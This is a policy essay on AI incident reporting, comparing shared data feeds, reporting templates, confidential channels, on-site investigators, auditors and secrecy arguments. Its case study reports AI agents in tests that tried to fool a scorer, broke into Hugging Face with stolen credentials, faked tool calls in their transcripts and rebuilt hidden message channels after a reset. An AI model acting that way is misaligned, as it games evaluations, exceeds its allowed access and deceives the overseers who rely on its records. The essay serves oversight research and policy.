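| Date of event | 3 November 2026 (known) | 9 November 2026 (known) |
| Date of detection | 5 November 2026 (known) | 9 November 2026 (known) |
| Model and version | M-77, version 4.2 (known) | M-77, version 4.2 (known) |
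| Type of failure | Wrong unit | Wrong unit |
| What the system did | Recommended 154 mg; the correct dose was 70 mg | Recommended 330 mg; the correct dose was 150 mg |
| Outcome | Bleeding; patient treated | None; a nurse noticed |
| Suspected cause | Unknown | Unknown |
| Evidence | Full prompt and answer; cloud provider's copy expires on 3 December | Time and model version only; cloud provider's copy expires on 9 December |

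Each firm on its own would probably look for the mistake in its own instructions to the model. The overseer's software compares new records with recent ones and finds two from unrelated products, six days apart, with the same model version and type of failure. That makes a change in the model a more likely explanation.

The match between the two incidents does not prove that the change from version 4.1 to 4.2 caused them. Both firms might receive patient weights from the same brand of hospital record software, which could have stopped sending the unit. To find out, an investigator would rerun both prompts on each version, with and without the unit. The second firm did not keep its prompt, so the investigator would have to get it from the cloud provider by 9 December, which is possible because the incidents were matched early.

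The overseer can also query both firms for the number of doses they calculated with each version. Suppose they reported 2 unit errors in 200,000 calculations with version 4.1, and by the end of November had reported 12 in 150,000 with version 4.2. The rate would have risen from 1 to 8 per 100,000. Part of that increase could come from the first two reports, because firms that know about a fault look for it. The developer could ask its other customers to check old records as well as new ones, which would help separate a real increase from the effect of closer checking.

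### Whether existing templates would allow the match

The two records match because both firms named the model version and described the failure in the same words. Companies filling in today's templates often would not do this.

The most international template comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks and reduced them to 29. They argue that countries should agree on a common format now because aligning separate systems later would be expensive. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) says it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a third template, which lists components for compulsory reports.

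The table below relies largely on a comparison by Sidhu and colleagues. The fields they describe for the Commission include a serial number, which fits the Commission's template for high-risk systems. The Commission issued a separate template for general-purpose models in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

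| | OECD | CSET | European Commission, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to one | Incidents and near misses | Serious incidents |
| System | Name and version of the system or product (optional); its task and autonomy | Technical data, including system cards, model cards and datasheets | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions |
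| Time | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Timeline of the incident | Start, end and detection dates |
| Cause | Set categories from the first report | Set categories from the first report | Open questions at first; definitive cause in the final report |
| Harm | Seven named types; five levels from hazard to disaster | Type and severity, plus whether people could avoid the system, whether the harm can be remedied, and how often it occurs | Type and severity |
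| People affected | Groups such as children, workers and businesses | Affected individuals and organisations | Users |

The three templates are most alike in how they describe harm, so an overseer could probably combine reports from all of them to count physical injuries. They differ much more in how they describe the system, and the hospital match depends on that description.

Only seven of the OECD's 29 criteria are compulsory: the title, the description, the system's role in the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name, its version and the date are optional. A valid report of the overdose could therefore state that a medical assistant recommended too much blood thinner, but omit everything an overseer would need to connect it with the second firm's report. This is reasonable for a form that members of the public can fill in, since a patient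 cannot know the version. Perset and colleagues say that others may make more fields compulsory, and an interface for companies would have to do so.

The Commission's template has a different weakness. Its fields precisely identify the product, including the software version of the dosing assistant, but not the model inside it. Reports on two products that use the same model would have nothing in common in these fields. The template for general-purpose models covers the model, but the model's developer fills it in, and in the hospital case the developer has neither the prompt nor the outcome. CSET's request for model cards, which describe a particular model, could provide the missing identification. The template by Sidhu and colleagues requires the model's name and version and lets the reporter repeat these fields for each system involved.

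Existing public databases are even harder to join. Agarwal and Nene compared the AI Incident Database (AIID) with AIAAIC, using data from May 2024. Only six fields were compatible: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. Only AIAAIC recorded the country and industry, and it left out who was harmed, which AIID recorded. Combining the two therefore could not show how many patients AI systems had harmed in each country. Neither offered an API, so researchers had to download a spreadsheet from one and weekly files from the other.

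In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose a common schema with 30 fields and check which of these the two databases already have. Neither database recorded the application's version or the incident's severity or cause. A shared schema would not settle what belongs in a database. For example, AIAAIC listed smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, which is a harm of the AI industry but not a failure of an AI system.

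The databases also reflect the few people who maintain them. In the May 2024 data, four named people had submitted about half of AIID's 657 incidents, and the most common sources were American and British news outlets. AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents, so adding the two databases together would count some events twice. These collections are still valuable because they are public and include events that no law requires companies to report, but they cannot do what supporters want a shared interface to do.

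### Failures that nobody has listed

A schema covers the failures its designers anticipated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a list of AI techniques from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which would now put most incidents under "other". The OECD's 2025 template already has a similar problem. Its options for how an AI system is related to an incident include direct cause, contributing factor, overreliance and human error. None of them covers a system taking a significant action that nobody had instructed, which the US government's 2026 guidance treats as central. Someone reporting the Hugging Face breach would have to choose either "other" or "direct cause", which is true but would also describe an AI system's role in a wrong drug dose.

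Critics can add that a fixed form may do harm. Staff who have to choose from a menu may pick the nearest option and stop thinking, and an overseer who searches only the menu fields would then find nothing unusual. A schema is worst at handling the most important case, which is the first instance of a new failure.

Free text gives supporters a partial answer. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the Food and Drug Administration's reporting systems reveal risks that the agency did not specify in advance, from drug reactions to confusing labels. Language models have also made free text much easier to search. Abraham and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort all 1,200 incidents then in AIID. If regulators added "uninstructed action" to a schema next year, software could use the descriptions of earlier cases to label them.

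The schema can also change. STIX allows organisations to define extensions, so a group of hospitals could add fields for drug and dose without waiting for everyone else. Gailmard and colleagues recommend regular reviews of what companies must report, citing California's data breach law, which the state amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers. However, each change makes it harder to compare reports over time. If "wrong unit" becomes a separate category in January, a jump in unit errors may only mean that people have started using the new category.

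Relabelling descriptions with software doesn't help if the company never logged the relevant facts, such as a tool call. The reasoning trace may not supply them either. According to Matias and Zhang, training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and no reliable method exists to minimise this. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the compulsory core small and the logs detailed, and to let people report odd events outside the form. It is a weaker argument against having a common core at all, since the hospital match needed only the model version and the type of failure.

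### Models on private machines

Many AI systems will never connect to any interface, because an open-weight model on a private computer sends no telemetry. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data from many small hosts of this kind would be difficult.

Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Any report of such a worm would have to come from someone other than the person who released it.

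Nobody holds records of how many people use deepfake software, so researchers have to estimate it. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents reported in the press and estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a website for sharing code. After adjusting for this estimate and for media attention, they found that incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of data. Bookmarks are a poor measure of use, since one person may bookmark a tool and never run it while another makes thousands of fakes. Abraham and colleagues also contrast deepfakes with self-driving cars. Uber suspended its tests at once after a fatal crash in 2018, but no company could have recalled the deepfake tools, because people had already copied them thousands of times.

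How much an interface would miss depends on who runs the model. If a software firm runs an open-weight model on rented servers, the cloud provider is still a host and may have data on its use. If a hospital runs one on its own computers, it has all the prompts and outputs, and it could report an overdose more completely than the hospital in the earlier example. But the law would have to require the hospital to report, and the American state laws apply only to developers of frontier models. Matias and Zhang criticize New York's RAISE Act for this limit and argue that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a system.

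That still leaves individuals who run models privately and don't want to be found. Overseers would have to learn about the harm they cause from those it reaches, such as the platform that carries a fake video or the company whose network the worm enters. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 but not after later, broader measures such as the EU AI Act. This fits the idea that platforms are a useful point of control, but the evidence is thin because the press had reported very few deepfake incidents by 2020. Platforms and victims could report through the same interface, though their reports would describe the damage and usually not the model or prompt that caused it.

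## The case for confidential reports and investigators on site

Incident data can show that two failures look alike without showing why either happened. Supporters of confidential reporting believe that explanations come mostly from employees who admit what went wrong and from investigators who can question them, read the complete logs and run the model. They think a permanent data feed would add little because the most useful facts are often ones that nobody thought to create a field for.

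### What people notice first

Automated monitors miss many AI failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, as cited earlier, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools made for other kinds of service. Such monitors can detect that a server has stopped responding, but they are much worse at detecting a fluent answer that is wrong, and users often reported those failures themselves.

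In the hospital example, an interface that forwarded only the monitors' alerts would have carried nothing about the overdose until somebody wrote a report.

The study counts service failures, though, not harms to people. Monitors still caught most incidents, and their share should grow as the services mature. The data are from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may already be smaller.

People are also a good source on near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews how nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, report incidents. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, so most of what a hospital could learn comes from events that injured no one. The nurse who stopped the child's 330-milligram dose can explain what made her suspicious, whereas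 the software's log might show only that she entered a different number.

People who notice a problem do not usually report it to the government. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a public authority 10% of the time. One remedy is to open several channels, each for a group likely to know about incidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, with separate ones for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

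### Learning and punishment

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- whether its purpose is to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them
- who reports, and to whom
- whether it covers safety, violations of rights, or security
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

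A reporting system's purpose affects most other choices about its design. An engineer is more likely to describe her own mistake if the recipient of her report cannot fine her employer, but a regulator that wants to hold the employer responsible needs names and the power to impose penalties. Wei and Heim found that few systems both encourage candid reports and hold companies responsible, and suggest that governments may need separate systems for each.

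Aviation uses both confidential reports and on-site investigators. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports since 1975. The reports go to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. Accidents are investigated by a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which also has no regulatory authority. It lets outside experts and the parties involved take part, so companies have a reason to cooperate: they learn what the investigators know.

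American railways copied the aviation system, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Their experience suggests that confidentiality, though perhaps necessary, is not enough to ensure candour. Wei and Heim doubt that a similar system would do better in AI. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and their products cause harm in many industries at once. Some of the FAA's other programmes also depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI companies.

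*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes an American hub for reporting AI incidents, based on the aviation model. NIST would run the hub because it sets standards but does not enforce them. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report voluntarily and reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, who could follow up on credible threats. A company that shared a redacted version of its report with others could see more of their reports, or see them sooner. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year.

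Croxton and colleagues want the form to accept as much information as possible but require as little as possible, so that companies do not fear leaks or give up halfway. This conflicts with the shared interface, which needs compulsory fields to match reports. A form with fewer compulsory fields might bring in more reports, but some would lack the model version.

The federal guidance of October 2026 has since opened voluntary channels to NIST and two security agencies, so part of the proposal now exists. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a report for CSET, gives a reason not to rely on voluntary channels alone. It found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. The report recommends a compulsory channel for specified incidents, a voluntary one for the rest, and a third for the public, all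 collecting the same minimum information. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend changes, as transport safety boards do.

Dixon and Frase also recommend exploring automated data collection, so supporting investigators doesn't require opposing data feeds. The dispute is mainly about which should get money and political effort first, and whether companies will be candid if overseers also have a permanent connection to their systems.

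### GovAI's seven recommendations

The most recent proposals are in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI policy research centre. It uses the breach of Hugging Face to show gaps in existing laws. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report, and EU law does not require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with one another.

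GovAI recommends seven changes:

- Companies would have to report near misses.
- The duty would cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
- Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Developers would need more reliable ways to attribute an action to the agent that took it.
- The rules would specify which data developers must preserve.
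- Governments would test safe harbours, which shield a company from some penalties or lawsuits if it reports promptly and fully.
- Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that they had made them, and the lessons would reach the whole industry.

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show what the first two changes might add. The timeline comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models. On 26 June, agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, where they were also leaving messages for one another. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. The company paused some tests, moved to a fresh copy of the store and approved a restart on 7 July. By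 the evening of 8 July, new agents had found ways to send messages through the fresh copy.

Nobody outside OpenAI had yet suffered harm that would clearly have triggered a report. Under GovAI's rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in, but a regulator would have had only days to respond. The report would have helped only if someone had quickly asked whether agents could still communicate through the store.

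Several of these recommendations, such as preserving data and reporting near misses, would help a shared interface just as much. But GovAI's emphasis on independent investigation and early candour lends more support to the case for investigators on site.

### What an investigator needs to find the cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how companies built the system, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in handling the task, in which the agent overlooks an input, misunderstands it, chooses a bad action or carries out a good one badly. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

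The overdose could involve all three. A weight sent without a unit is a contextual factor, and a deleted instruction about pounds is a system factor. The model may then have overlooked the missing unit, or it may have noticed and assumed kilograms anyway. A form would record "wrong unit" in every case, but the hospital would have to fix its records if the unit was missing, and the software firm would have to fix its instructions if the one about pounds was deleted.

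Different records test these explanations. A change log can show that the firm edited its instructions. Tool records can show what the hospital's system returned when the assistant requested the patient's weight, and what the patient's file contained before and after, which matters if a nurse has since corrected it. The model's reasoning trace can provide evidence about all three kinds of cause. Rerunning the case also requires the original settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, because the error might not reappear at a different temperature.

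Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs for a default period, and for longer once an investigation begins or when agents do risky work, such as making purchases from users' accounts. They accept that investigators may be unable to reconstruct an incident if the developer has agreed to store nothing, but suggest that strictly limiting who qualifies for such agreements could at least reduce some kinds of misuse.

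Sometimes even a company with all the records cannot easily find the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had combined badly although each had looked beneficial by itself. Usage data could have revealed the flattery, but to find out which changes produced it, an investigator would have to talk to the people who made them and test the changes separately.

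### Auditors inside the companies

Auditors, unlike investigators, can examine a company before something goes wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use. They could see model internals, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power, and they could interview employees. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors might read documents on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarise what the auditors cannot see directly.

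Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considerable reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
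| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across all relevant systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the levels feasible in January, then, a determined company might still deceive its auditors.

An audit also goes out of date when the company changes its model. Brundage and colleagues propose that conclusions expire once their main assumptions no longer hold, and that audits include automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as how a model responds through its API. Their plan for deep access therefore includes its own continuous data connection. Unlike the shared interface, this connection would not require records from different companies to share one schema.

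In the United States, outside audits of AI developers currently depend on promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord in September 2026. It contained four commitments, but the companies and the government's task force did not agree on dates for them until December. According to Stan, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for completing an audit, and the dated commitments do not specify what the auditor may see, so a company could meet the hiring deadline while giving its auditor very little access.

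Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than this. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as unfinished versions of models, source code and monitoring systems. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

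Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

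Conversations with employees come under a stricter rule. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or if it could establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm something, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. Readers would then know that something was missing, but might not know what.

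METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The four agreements thus range from something close to an audit to something closer to technical help.

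### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn on site. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

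METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

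The access was generous in some ways and limited in others. The table compares it with the kinds of information that Ezell and colleagues say investigators need.

| Information needed | What METR had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning | Nearly a tenth of the agents' activity on their main message board; exact times for most actions |
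| Access to the model | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents | The research prototype behind the other 95% or so |
| System documentation | The agents' instructions and explanations from nine researchers | An account of how training had produced the behaviour, which was out of scope |
| Tool information | More than 70,000 messages and files from the software store | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; some messages sent by other routes |

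OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could not rerun the main model with different instructions to see whether it would behave the same way.

METR's findings still changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

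In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found one another on the message board. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the hidden strings. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong route, so they searched for ways to fool it. About 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have submitted the calculated strings and received full marks.

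The two explanations call for different fixes. Protecting the answers better would help if the agents wanted to steal them, but if they attacked because they could not complete the tasks and had found a way to organise, removing impossible tasks and isolating the agents properly would do more. A company filling in a "cause" field in July could honestly have given the less accurate explanation.

Repeated visits also helped. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it shared a broader, partly overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. On their third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE" in the messages was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many of the others. They had thought it meant a stage of a project. An overseer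 that received only the first batch through an API might never have discovered the mistake.

The investigation also showed that agents can falsify automatic records. Some learned to fake tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations were visible elsewhere in the transcripts. A permanent feed containing only tool calls would have passed on the false entries without that context.

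People with deep access struggled too. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Its analyses ran to more than a thousand pages and contained errors, such as invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

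METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. It thinks agents are unlikely to have altered the message records, but it cannot be sure because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that held them. The agreed scope did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its own investigation, but METR neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor checked its claims.

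### Scarce, voluntary and hard to compare

Supporters of a shared interface reply that few incidents will ever receive this much attention. Three specialists spent six days on site and used $400,000 of computing on a single event, and they still left much of the reading to an unreliable model. Few people are qualified to do this work, and METR appears in both the Hugging Face investigation and OpenAI's new programme of embedded evaluators. Brundage and colleagues list rapidly increasing the number of auditors, without a loss of quality, among the most urgent challenges. Until there are more auditors, somebody has to decide which incidents deserve a visit, and a feed of comparable reports would help.

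The dependence on consent is harder to answer. METR acknowledges that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. The investigators stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI did share more data when they asked. But investigators who rely on companies to invite them back have a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks them to be.

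Legislation could reduce this dependence by giving an agency like the one Dixon and Frase propose the power to enter without an invitation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Congress has not passed, includes independent audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. However, Wei and Heim warn that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which could leave investigators with less to examine even if they have a legal right to enter. This is one reason GovAI combines investigations with rules on preserving data.

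Separate investigations also do not give overseers a searchable record. METR could describe the agents' message board in detail, but the agreed questions excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. Its report mentions that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. If reports used common fields for such behaviour, overseers could count these cases and look for shared causes, such as similar training methods or the same software store.

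METR has tried to make such comparisons. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically. This gives outsiders a view across several companies without a permanent connection, but only at intervals. The first report covered February and March 2026, and OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since at least May.

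## The case for keeping deployment data secret

Opponents of wider access want companies to control deployment data in general, as the companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* controlled their confidential details. They also want companies to give overseers only what the law requires.

Few companies argue for complete secrecy. The closest thing to a joint position comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes compulsory incident reports as a legitimate tool if the law defines incidents narrowly. The Forum argues that broad definitions would bury serious cases under trivial ones, and that voluntary exchange suits most near misses better. Trade groups are blunter. NetChoice, which represents technology companies,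 told the press that the audit and data-sharing duties in a bipartisan federal bill "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The full case for secrecy rests on five grounds: trade secrets, market information, security, privacy and contracts, and competition law. These are reasons to keep different data from different people, so an interface could address one without addressing another.

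### Methods, prompts and filters

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. The law protects it only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that shares it without a promise of confidentiality may lose that protection. Maienza's *Trade secrets in the AI era* explains that an AI company's advantage often lies in how it trained its system rather than in the source code. Developers therefore rely on secrecy alongside or instead of patents.

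The software firm behind the hospital's dosing assistant did not train the model, so much of what it owns is its system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to every request. Suppose the firm spent a year working out with pharmacists how those instructions should handle kidney disease, missing units and conflicting weights. A complete activity log would contain the instructions word for word, and a rival with one entry could copy them in an afternoon. Disclosing a safety filter's settings carries the same risk, and those settings would also interest people who want to get past the filter.

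A large collection of a model's ordinary answers is valuable because it can be used for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed information in 2026 about Chinese companies doing this on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that such copying had helped reduce the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. If conversations with every leading model were kept in a central store, a thief could find the same material in one place.

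### What monthly counts reveal

Usage volumes, customer lists and costs show competitors which markets are profitable. Even totals without company names can reveal this. Suppose a regulator publishes the number of requests that AI models receive from hospitals each month, and two developers, A and B, handle nearly all of them. The figures below are invented.

| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
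| Published total | 50 million | 62 million |
| A's own count | 30 million | 30 million |
| B's count, by subtraction | 20 million | 32 million |

If B's list price is 2 cents a request, A can estimate that B's monthly hospital sales rose from $400,000 to $640,000. Suppose also that a large hospital group announced in November that it had started using AI assistants, and that A did not win the contract. The group probably accounts for most of B's 12 million extra requests, so its business is worth up to $240,000 a month to B. From this, A can work out how large a discount it could afford to offer the group. The estimate is free to A but rough, since B may give discounts of its own and may have gained other customers.

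With three suppliers, A would learn only the combined sales of the other two. Statistical offices often withhold a figure if only one or two companies contribute to it. An AI regulator could do the same, but because few companies develop leading models, it might have to withhold many of the most useful figures. Competitors learn nothing this way if the regulator keeps each company's numbers to itself, so the market-information argument is mainly an objection to what the regulator publishes or sends back to the industry, plus a worry about leaks. An official who saw a listed company's figures early could also trade on them.

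### Lists of weaknesses

People can use an incident record to cause the incident again. If Microsoft had reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, before repairing it, others could have learned from the report how to write the malicious email that exploits it. Short deadlines increase this risk because a company may have to file its report before it finishes the repair.

Pooling the records makes them a more attractive target for attackers. In January 2024 attackers broke into an online system run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, where chemical plants had filed assessments of their vulnerabilities. CISA found no evidence that the attackers had copied anything, but warned the plants that the attackers might have seen the files. A shared database of unfixed flaws in every large developer's AI systems would be at least as attractive.

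Letting auditors test a model carries a further risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use ordinary API access to infer how a model works, extract some of its training data, distil it or defeat its safeguards. A stolen auditor's login, which would have fewer limits than a customer's, could lead to more damage than a stolen audit report.

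### Patients, customers and promises

The doctor's request to the dosing assistant contained a patient's weight and medicine, and perhaps her medical history. Deleting her name might not hide her identity, since anyone who knew which patient at that hospital had bled on 5 November could recognise her. She gave the hospital this information for her treatment, not for a regulator's use.

Contracts also support the case for secrecy. Some business customers choose an AI service because it stores nothing, as Amazon's strictest setting and OpenAI's zero-retention terms allow. A law requiring providers to supply conversations would first have to make them keep those conversations, creating a sensitive record that would then need protection. This is the strongest part of the privacy argument, and it applies equally to investigators' requests for complete logs.

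OpenAI has made a version of this argument in court. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The case had nothing to do with safety, which shows that once a record exists, people with different aims can ask a court for it.

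### When rivals exchange data

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but companies that know one another's prices, costs and output can keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Courts usually judge an exchange on its facts under the "rule of reason", which weighs its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers at AI developers are unwilling to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly, even about security problems.

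A company that reports only to a regulator has little to fear from this, because it is not exchanging anything with a rival. The problem arises if the regulator passes records on to other companies. If developers A and B could read each other's monthly figures through the interface, they would not need the subtraction above, and each would quickly see whether the other had cut its prices to win customers. A shared interface can avoid most of the problem by letting companies see each other's faults and warnings but not their sales.

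### Which data are most sensitive

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds a trade-off even when the auditors work for the company. Technical information such as logs and code gives better assurance than policies and organisation charts, but creates more risk if it leaks. The ratings below apply the same reasoning to outside overseers and are judgements rather than measurements.

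| Data | Value to an overseer | Value to a rival | Harm if leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident narrative | High: what happened and who was hurt | Low to medium: ammunition for sales staff | Medium; high if it describes an unrepaired flaw or identifies a patient |
| Model version | High: connects incidents in different products | Low: customers often know it already | Low, except for unreleased models |
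| Safety-flag rates | Medium: show changes within one company | Medium: hint at how strict the filters are | Medium: may show attackers what filters miss |
| Usage by sector | High: the denominator for incident rates | High: shows where demand is growing | Low for the public, high for the company |
| Raw conversations | High in an investigation, low as routine data | High: customers' business and material for distillation | Very high |
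| System prompts | High when the cause is unclear | High: sometimes most of a product | Medium to high: copying, and help for attackers |
| Model internals | Low for most incidents, high if a model may be deceiving its developer | Very high | Very high: nobody can recall stolen weights |

Some of these data are easy to misinterpret. If a company's safety flags rise from 1% to 3% of requests, its customers may be misusing the model more, or the company may have tightened its filter. An overseer that ranked companies by the share of requests flagged could punish the most careful company.

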